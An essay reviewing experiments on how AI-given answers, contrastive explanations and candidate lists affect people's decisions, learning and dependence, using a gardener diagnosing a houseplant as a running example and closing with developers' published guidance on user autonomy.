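In a follow-up to their experiment on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues gave 50 more people slightly longer conformal lists, with an average of 2.8 candidates instead of 2.5. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This difference could be chance, but the likely reason is that the follow-up had fewer lists with only one answer. People did about equally well on lists of the same length in both versions.

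*Give Me a Choice* (2024) compared people whose options an AI had narrowed to one, two, four or six actions. Those with one action made better and faster decisions but felt less autonomous. Accuracy and speed did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six. The advantage of a single action probably reflects how good the AI was, since people with one action had little left to decide. The feeling of autonomy also doesn't measure how well people could have decided without the AI.

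Psychologists have long debated choice overload, the idea that too many options make people choose badly or not at all. In a 2000 experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers were less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 varieties than after seeing six. But *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult or people were unsure what they wanted.

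Most of that research concerns shopping and similar choices, where people are looking for something they like. A gardener with a sick plant needs the true cause, and she can be comfortable with her choice and still be wrong. Still, the conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified fit her situation fairly well if she knows little about plants and the model only names possible causes. Five causes may be too many for her to choose among unless the differences between them are clear.

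## Do people reason better on their own afterwards?

A gardener who picks the right cause from a model's shortlist may or may not be able to diagnose the problem without it. The experiments on shortlists don't show which, because they scored people who still had the list, and a test of dependence has to take the system away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a recurring result in such tests, in which people perform better while they have AI, but afterwards their own ability is either unchanged or lower. The outcome varies a lot with how the interaction works, so the form of a model's answer could matter.

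### Explanations that teach

Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) found that people who got recommendations with explanations didn't become better at making decisions, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned. People who got only the explanations did learn, likely because they had to work out what followed from them, whereas people who also got a recommendation could decide without using the explanation.

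Gajos then worked with Zana Buçinca and others to test whether a different kind of explanation could teach people even when it came with a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and fairly inactive, wants to build muscle and flexibility, and enjoys indoor group activities. Participants chose alone for five characters, with whatever help their group received for the next 14, and alone again for the last five.

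An ordinary explanation for recommending Pilates to Natalie listed everything in favour of Pilates. A contrastive explanation covered only the points on which Pilates differed from the exercise many people would choose, resistance training. Participants read that resistance training may build more muscle but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

To write these explanations, the researchers had to guess which other exercise a participant would be tempted to choose. They collected choices from people who had no help and trained a simple model to predict them from each character's fitness, goals and preferences. The contrasting option was the exercise with the highest score from this model, excluding the AI's recommendation. Everyone who saw these explanations got the same contrasting option for a given character, even though people in the first study often disagreed.

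Another group saw the AI's choice contrasted with an exercise picked at random. A third group chose an exercise first, then saw why the AI had chosen a different one.

| Help with the 14 middle cases | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32% |
| Recommendation with reasons for it | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random option | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 59% | 43% |
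| Contrast with the option people were likely to choose | 58% | 47% |

The final scores take account of how well people did on the first five cases. People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with a likely human choice did significantly better afterwards than people who saw only reasons for the recommendation. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI.

Contrasting the answer with a random alternative raised the later score by only two points over the ordinary explanation. Contrasting it with a tempting alternative seemed to help more, though the six-point gap between the two kinds of contrast could be chance. A gardener who suspects a nitrogen shortage may therefore learn more from an explanation of why it isn't nitrogen than from a mention of spider mites.

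Over-reliance stayed the same, probably because of how the researchers made the AI fail. It was wrong about four of the 14 characters. In those cases it recommended the wrong exercise people were most likely to choose and contrasted it with the next most tempting wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues think people compared two poor options and took the better one. A real model's second candidate is sometimes right when its first is wrong, so a contrast could work better in practice.

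Answering first didn't reduce over-reliance either, although it had in earlier experiments on cognitive forcing. The researchers suggest that an argument aimed at the person's own answer was more persuasive than a general one. Some people would have chosen the tempting wrong exercise without any advice, so the percentages in the table overstate the AI's influence. But the AI still made people less accurate in these cases. People with its help got 14% of them right, compared with 29% for people without it.

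Participants did learn, but even the best group got fewer than half of the later cases right, and the test came straight after the practice. The test also gave everyone the same seven exercises to choose from, so it measured how well they chose among options, not whether they could think of their own. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they improved.

### Tutors that give the answer

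The explanations in that experiment were short and fixed, whereas a student can ask a chatbot for the whole solution. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without it, then 17% worse on an exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave hints, which Liu says partly reduced the harm.

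Liu ran similar experiments with adults and fractions. GPT-5 was available in a sidebar with the solution to each problem ready, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning for the last three. People who had used it solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout.

That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions, but people with AI could pass this check by copying. It removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had AI, so the AI group kept more people who were weak at fractions. A second experiment excluded people based on a test everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is still statistically significant.

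The second experiment also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst and gave up most often. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no assistant. Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. Ignoring an assistant can't teach anyone more about fractions than not having one, yet people who ignored it (third row) scored 12 points higher than people who had none. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions to begin with, and the three easy problems in the first test were too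 few to reveal it.

A fraction problem has one right answer, so a range answer would make little sense here. The closest comparison is a hint, which leaves the person to finish the problem, much as a list of causes leaves the gardener to choose one.

### Learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could ask a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Participants knew the quiz was coming, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place.

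InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. AI didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes composing a single question.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while people with AI typically ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding the ideas that the quiz tested, so working through them was useful practice, though frustrating, and people with AI got less of it.

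Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Let it write everything from the start | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
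| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Long conversations didn't guarantee learning. People who repeatedly asked the AI for fixes took longest and scored lowest, while those who asked about concepts finished sooner and scored much higher. But apart from the last two people, even the successful groups only matched the 67% that programmers scored without AI. Their ways of using AI seem to have preserved learning without adding to it.

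The groups are tiny, and again people chose their own approach, so a curious programmer might both ask about concepts and learn more from any task. Yao (2026) found a related split in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records went with slower improvement, but this was not the case among users on the rosters of two elite contests. Yao suggests that qualifying for these contests, which ban AI, selects people who use AI to supplement their practice instead of replacing it. The same tool may therefore affect people differently, though records of behaviour can't prove this.

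These programmers failed to gain a skill, which isn't the same as becoming dependent. Losing a skill takes longer to observe, because people must have it first. Buçinca and colleagues cite the case of accountants whose firm had used software to manage its fixed assets for years. The firm learned how much skill they had lost only when it gave up the software.

### Homework and supervised tests

Rismanchian and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and the publisher McGraw Hill, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory, using ten years of records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things around on the screen. Anything else that made students faster or weaker at mathematics in general should affect both kinds of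 problem.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. The difference reached 27% after eleven quarters. It was 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. Ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use AI, showed no detectable change. In supervised placement tests, college students spent as long on word problems as before.

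The researchers also found that in supervised placement tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. In unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI during the test.

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller fall in the chance of one. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, but Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* reported that students were "25% less likely" to answer correctly. If students used to get 70% of word problems right, their odds were 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33. Three-quarters of that is 1.75, which corresponds to 64%. So the drop is about six points, or 9% of the original figure. The estimate is also imprecise, and on the same assumption the true drop could be anywhere from less than one point to about 13.

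The data don't connect the faster homework with the weaker test results, because the two sets of records come from different students and the researchers never observed anyone using AI. They argue that only AI could make supervised scores fall while unsupervised scores rise. But the rise could come from cheating and the fall from something else. For example, if recent students read less well for other reasons, they would do worse on supervised word problems but could still paste them into a chatbot at home. AI is a plausible cause of both changes, and the randomised trials make it more plausible, but the rise in unsupervised scores doesn't prove that AI caused the fall in supervised ones.

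Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill. The records can't show whether the students asked chatbots for a solution, a hint or several approaches to compare.

### Four weeks with a fact-checking chatbot

Checking the news is closer to the gardener's situation, because there are usually competing explanations for a suspicious picture. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether pictures with headlines were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone. They were 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot, but by week four their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3 points.

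This second figure compares the final test in week four with the final test in the first session. Both came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, so the first-session score isn't a baseline from before people had ever used it. The researchers also tested people at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot that day. On those tests, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could easily be chance.

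People in the study probably didn't learn to spot fakes, since neither measure improved. The evidence that they lost their earlier ability is much weaker. The decline after conversations may reflect a temporary drop in vigilance, because people became worse at recognising fake items but not real ones. The researchers also mention fatigue.

No group went through the four weeks without the chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the decline the chatbot caused. Participants may have put less effort into their third 40-minute session than their first, or the later items may have been harder. Of the 105 people who began the study, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

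The chatbot's instructions matter as much as the missing control group. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o with Google search results, to "very effectively persuade users" to accept the correct verdict. They adapted these instructions from Costello's work on conspiracy theories, which aimed to change a belief. They also removed the six items that the chatbot had misjudged in advance, so people had good reason to trust it.

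In one sample conversation, a participant doubts a real photo of people voting in Kyrgyzstan because it shows soldiers. The chatbot replies that credible outlets reported the vote, that soldiers often guard elections and that the building is probably a gymnasium. The participant ends up 100% sure that the photo is real. They have learned something about Kyrgyzstan but little about how to check other photos. In another conversation, a participant rightly suspects a fake picture of the World Economic Forum and asks who runs the organisation and what good it has done. The chatbot answers without pointing out anything wrong with the picture.

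Results varied with the chatbot's tactics, which the researchers identified using a language model and compared with people's accuracy on fake items. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new items afterwards (0.29). Koralus would hope to see this pattern from an AI that acts like a philosophy tutor. But guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people had done before the conversation. The chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes.

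Conversations in which the chatbot played devil's advocate were associated with much lower accuracy at the time (−0.56) and somewhat lower accuracy afterwards (−0.24). This is weak evidence against showing people the opposing case, because the analysis included only six such conversations and people who were wrong to begin with gave the chatbot more to argue against.

Participants' own accounts are hard to interpret too. The researchers say 18 of the 67 started out sceptical and came to believe the AI was teaching them, even though the group's accuracy didn't improve. They sorted everyone else into similar types, but used the same quote from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

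### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies gave one group single answers and another group several candidate explanations, then compared how well the two groups did on their own. The work on contrastive explanations comes closest, but each explanation still recommended a single exercise. In a direct test, people could diagnose 20 or 30 houseplants over several sessions, with each group getting a different kind of help.

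| Group | Does the model recommend a cause? | Which causes does it discuss? |
|---|---|---|
| No model | No | None |
| Single answer | Yes | One |
| Single answer that rules out a rival | Yes | Two |
| Range answer with a recommendation | Yes | Three |
| Range answer without a recommendation | No | Three |
| The person lists causes, then sees the range answer without a recommendation | No | Three |

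Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether extra candidates help when the reply still recommends one. Comparing the fourth and fifth would show the effect of the recommendation, and comparing the last two would show whether people benefit from thinking of causes first. All the replies should draw on the same set of diagnoses, be about equally long, and be wrong at a realistic rate. Otherwise a range answer might do better only because it contained more facts.

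Participants would take the same kinds of test before the practice, a day after it and a month later. The delay would help separate a lost skill from tiredness, which the news study couldn't do. On each occasion there would be three tasks:

1. Look at a new plant and write down every cause worth checking.
2. Look at another plant and choose among three causes, using the evidence.
3. Look at a third plant with a model's list that omits the true cause, and say whether anything is missing.

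The open question has to come first, because the lists in the other two tasks would remind people of causes they had forgotten. Botanists could decide in advance which causes are plausible for each plant, and people should lose points for implausible ones so that nobody gains by writing down everything they can think of. The third task would show whether people still look beyond a list when they have one, though it doesn't test unaided performance.

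Someone would have to supervise the tests, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI after the researchers had told them not to.

If people given several explanations did better on the first two tasks than people given one, the range would have supported their reasoning. If they chose better among given causes but thought of fewer themselves, they would have come to depend on the model less for conclusions and more for possible causes. If both groups did equally badly compared with people who had no model, people would have come to depend on the list as they did on the single answer.

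The experiment would need to be large. Researchers need about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. The advantage of contrastive over ordinary explanations was 0.35 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 130 people per group. The harm in Liu's second experiment was 0.20 standard deviations, which would take 400 people per group to detect, or 2,400 for all six groups.

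Half of the gardeners should already know how to diagnose a plant, because only people who have this skill can lose it. They would show dependence if they diagnosed plants worse on their own after using the model than before, while similar gardeners who did not use a model got no worse.

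## What does the model control when it writes the list?

If a list omits the true cause, a gardener can't correct it unless she notices the omission, and people are bad at noticing omissions. Whoever chooses the candidates can therefore steer her conclusion, while she feels that it is her own because she compared them and picked one herself. This is a serious objection to offering several explanations, since with a single answer she at least knows that she didn't make the choice.

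A model that lists possible causes has to leave some out, group or separate the rest, and put one first, so it can steer the user's reasoning without doing so deliberately.

### Causes missing from the list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge the possible reasons why a car won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible faults into branches, such as battery problems and fuel problems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later reported the study's results for three groups of students. One group of 93 saw a tree with six named branches, while two groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with only three. Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch and how many from "all other problems".

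| Cause | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Removed |
| Starting system | 20% | Removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | Removed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5% | Removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 47% | 61% |

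The last row adds up the shares of failures that the first group assigned to the removed branches and to "all other problems". Students with the first short tree should have put nearly half of all failures under "other", but they put 14% there and divided the rest among the listed causes. The instructions stated that the categories probably didn't cover everything.

The same thing could happen with a plant. Suppose the gardener, given a full list, would assign 35% to overwatering, 25% to nitrogen shortage, 15% to root disease, 10% to spider mites, 5% to poor light and 10% to other causes. If the model leaves out nitrogen shortage and spider mites, she should raise "other causes" to 45%. If she reacts like the students with the first short tree, she raises it only to about 16%, and her estimate for overwatering goes from 35% to about 54% even though she has learned nothing new about her plant.

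Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, averaging about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This seems slightly unfair to the mechanics. With the first short tree, they gave "other" 21.5% when it should have been 44%, so they moved about 41% of the missing probability there, whereas the students moved about 16%. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. A botanist would probably be harder to mislead than a beginner, who is more likely to need the list.

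Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the effect. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so might count a faulty starter as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

The third reason matters most for judging whether people are making a mistake. If a model's lists nearly always contain the main causes, a gardener who gives "other" a low probability is sensible. She goes wrong when a list is worse than usual but looks the same.

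A short list can also make the whole problem seem smaller. In a second study, people who saw a short tree judged a car less likely overall to fail to start. So if the gardener asks what could kill her plants while she is on holiday, a model that names two dangers may leave her less worried than one that names six.

### One cause or three?

A model can change how likely a cause seems without leaving anything out, by dividing the possibilities more or less finely. *Fault Trees* reports that people thought a branch was more important when it was presented as two branches.

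Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like this in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can seem differently likely. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis is:

*judged probability* = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

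Splitting a description into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call "unpacking", usually raises its total support. It reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws more attention to those they already had in mind. The table uses invented support values to show how this could affect the gardener's judgement.

| What the model lists | Support for overwatering | Support for everything else | Judged probability of overwatering |
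|---|---|---|---|
| Overwatering, or something else | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Overwatering, nitrogen shortage, root disease, spider mites, or something else | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 36% |
| Watering too often, watering too heavily, a pot that drains badly, or something else | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 4 | 64% |

Each list covers every possibility and contains no false statement, yet the judged probability of overwatering varies from 36% to 64%.

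Doctors are susceptible too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same two diagnoses plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On average, the doctors gave everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy a probability of 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, while ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19% to 15%, calculated by subtraction.

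Forgetting can't explain all of this. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%, although nobody could have forgotten that the man might die sooner or later than the outcome in their question. The physicians seem to have given too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about.

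These results show that people are inconsistent, but not which list leads to the better estimate. A longer list could make the doctors overrate rare conditions. Redelmeier and colleagues found a clearer practical effect when they asked 148 medical students what they would do. The students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had taken steroids for years to control lupus. One version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other named sinusitis and four alternatives, most of them more serious. With the first version, 20% of the students would order a brain scan, compared with 32% with the second.

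The first version resembles a model's reply of "probably sinusitis, but it could be something else". Both versions allow for other diagnoses, but students acted on that possibility more often when the version listed them. Redelmeier and colleagues don't say whether the woman needed a scan, so the longer list could have led students to catch a dangerous illness or to order an unnecessary test.

### Rivals that make the alternatives look weaker

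Naming more possibilities doesn't always make them seem more likely. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples didn't change people's probability estimates, while naming atypical ones lowered them. People thought that death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". The named diseases probably replaced the more common ones, such as heart disease, that people would otherwise have thought of.

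A model can use this to make the explanation it favours look strong while appearing open-minded. If the alternatives to overwatering are a gas leak, a rare virus "or something else", the gardener may think about gas leaks and forget nitrogen. The experiments on implausible "dud" alternatives suggest the same effect.

How varied the alternatives are also matters. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai compared lists of similar and varied examples in four experiments with 1,115 people. People judged it more likely that a businessman would visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". So if a model lists shortages of nitrogen, iron and magnesium, the gardener may think mainly about nutrients. A list of nitrogen shortage, spider mites and poor light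 would probably remind her of a wider range of causes.

Adding numbers can reverse the effect of a list. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then rated how likely infection was on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

| What people read after the 58% figure | Average rating |
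|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes all the infections | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause the infection | 61 |
| The same seven kinds, each with its own probability, adding up to 58% | 48 |

Seeing several small numbers seems to have made the total feel small. In another of Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments, people rated a headache as less likely when a drug caused headaches in 70.001% of users by two routes than when it caused them in 70% by a single route. Adding the second route, at 0.001%, made people think the risk was lower even though it was slightly higher.

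Probabilities therefore don't fully protect against framing. A model that says "a watering problem, 60%" could make the gardener less worried about water by splitting the 60% into 25%, 20% and 15%, even if it also states the total. The effect is moderate, though, and an unmarked slider measures how likely something feels, so it doesn't show that people would get the sum wrong if they had to write it down.

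### Order, detail and wording

Even an unranked list has a first item, and readers may take it for the most likely one. *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which researchers secretly changed the order of students' search results. The students tended to click on links near the top even when the researchers had put less relevant results there. That habit is sensible with a good search engine, but the gardener often can't tell whether a chatbot's list is ordered by probability, urgency or nothing at all.

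A language model can give overwatering a fluent paragraph and root disease four words. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a model make people more confident in its answers. *Fault Trees* reports that adding detail to some branches had only small effects, so unequal detail may matter less than expected, but the extra detail in a fault tree is just more items in a diagram.

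Wording can also turn a list into a recommendation. "Overwatering is the classic culprit, though some growers also mention nitrogen" implicitly ranks overwatering above nitrogen. If overwatering is much more common, the gardener should know this, but "about twice as common" would be more useful to her because she could look it up.

Experiments have shown that a model's suggestions can shift opinions, though these experiments didn't test lists of explanations. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. People who used it could reject every suggestion, but they were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers in a later survey shifted towards it too.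 A gardener choosing among three suggested causes is in a similar position, except that she can compare them with one another and with her plant.

### How varied are a model's candidates?

A narrow list of explanations does less damage if the next list is different. Unfortunately, a model seems to leave out the same explanations each time, and other models seem to leave them out too.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models generate candidate explanations from associations in text but don't test them against reality unless other systems help. They point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrological explanations. Their argument is conceptual, and other researchers think that models develop some internal picture of the world. On either view, the training text strongly influences which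 causes a model lists.

People don't write about causes in proportion to how often they occur. *Facts vs. Fears* reports that disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. People's estimates of how often each cause killed had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of such deaths the papers reported. Slovic and colleagues caution that the papers may have followed readers' interests instead of shaping them. A model that learns from what people write could similarly favour dramatic plant diseases over dull ones.

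Training on human preferences may narrow the candidates further. Companies ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so this training makes typical answers even more common. In a simple version of the argument, where several answers are equally good, training raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

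Suppose an untrained model names overwatering 50% of the time, nitrogen shortage 30% and root disease 20%. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, overwatering rises to about 66% and root disease falls to about 11%. For a gardener who asks three times, the chance of hearing about root disease at least once drops from 49% to 28%.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests a method of the same name, in which the user asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. A model tends to give the most typical reply to a request. If the request is for one joke about coffee, that reply is the most typical joke, but if it is for five jokes with probabilities, the reply is a varied set. In creative writing tests, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. This is encouraging for range answers, since the request has nearly the same form.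 But variety alone is not enough for a list of causes, which has to include the right one.

An experiment with writers also suggests that preference training is part of the cause. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays with one of two models. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not with the original GPT-3.

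Asking a second model may not add much variety. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 replies fell into two groups, one built on "time is a river" and one on "time is a weaver". A request for a metaphor has no right answer, so this agreement is a stronger sign of narrowness than agreement on a diagnosis would be.

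### More ideas for each person, fewer among everyone

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a very short story. Some had no AI, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers rated the stories as more novel and more useful when the writers had access to AI ideas. Access to up to five ideas raised the ratings more than access to one, and less creative writers gained the most.

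But the stories written with AI were also more similar to one another, and offering five ideas instead of one didn't restore the variety. Each writer had more ideas to choose from, but every writer's options came from the same model.

Later findings are mixed. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people who used ChatGPT produced ideas that overlapped more. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found that people who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse collection, though their individual ideas weren't more creative. In that experiment, people could also see ideas from earlier participants, so the AI ideas added to human ones rather than replacing them.

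Similar explanations are sometimes good, since a thousand gardeners who have all overwatered their plants should reach the same diagnosis. Similarity becomes a danger when the model regularly omits a cause. If the gardeners think for themselves, a few will suspect that cause and tell the others, but if they all start from the same three candidates, perhaps nobody will.

### A single answer hides more

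Most of these objections apply more strongly to a single answer, which is a fault tree with all but one branch removed. The gardener who reads only "overwatering" doesn't learn that a nitrogen shortage is another possible cause, so she can't object to how the model described or ranked it. She can also show a list to a neighbour who grows ferns, and he can see that spider mites are missing.

In Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, the named diagnosis looked stronger when the list was shorter. So if we worry that a model can push people towards overwatering as the explanation by listing weak alternatives, we should worry more when it lists none.

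However, a single answer may leave people more willing to look elsewhere, as it seemed to in Zhang and colleagues' image-labelling experiment. So although a single answer gives the model more control over what the gardener hears, a list may be more likely to end her search. If the true cause is on the list, she gains a chance of finding it, but otherwise she may stop looking too soon.

### Making omissions easier to notice

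A model should at least add "none of these" to its list, but this is a weak remedy. Fischhoff and colleagues gave students a category for other problems and warned them that they might need it, and the students still barely used it.

The entry "other causes" is more useful when it names some of them. The doctors gave the alternatives to gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy more weight once the list named three of them. A model could write "other causes, including pests, poor light and cold draughts", choosing common examples of different kinds. It could also estimate how often the cause is something it didn't list, although it would need a record of past cases to do this well. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, so a model following their advice wouldn't list three kinds of overwatering alongside one vague "disease".

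A model can also state how it chose the explanations. The gardener can then tell that a list of "the three most common causes in houseplants" could be missing a rare cause, and that a list of "the three you can treat at home" could be missing one she can't treat there. But the model generates this statement too, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the list. She can trust it more if she can check it, for example when the model takes the top three causes from a survey of houseplant problems and links to the survey.

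The last remedy is to ask the user for her own candidate explanation, as Miller's evaluative AI does, preferably before she sees the list. Afterwards, she may think only of causes similar to those on it. This suits the mechanics better than the students, because a beginner may have nothing to suggest. The model could instead ask a beginner what has changed recently. If she mentions that she moved the plant last week, the model could add a cold draught to the list.

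## When should a model give one answer, several, or a question?

A model's choice between giving a user one explanation, several or a question depends partly on how its developer trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Both companies want their models to help people think for themselves and to be honest and direct, but these aims can call for different replies.

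### What developers ask of their models

In the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy, partly by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

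Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also thinks people can reasonably depend on a model as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the model is reliable and their trust would change if it weren't.

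In the same document, Anthropic tells Claude to be direct. It calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason. Listing three causes to avoid committing to one would break this rule. But giving only one answer can also be the wrong response. Anthropic notes that a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. On politically sensitive subjects, it asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

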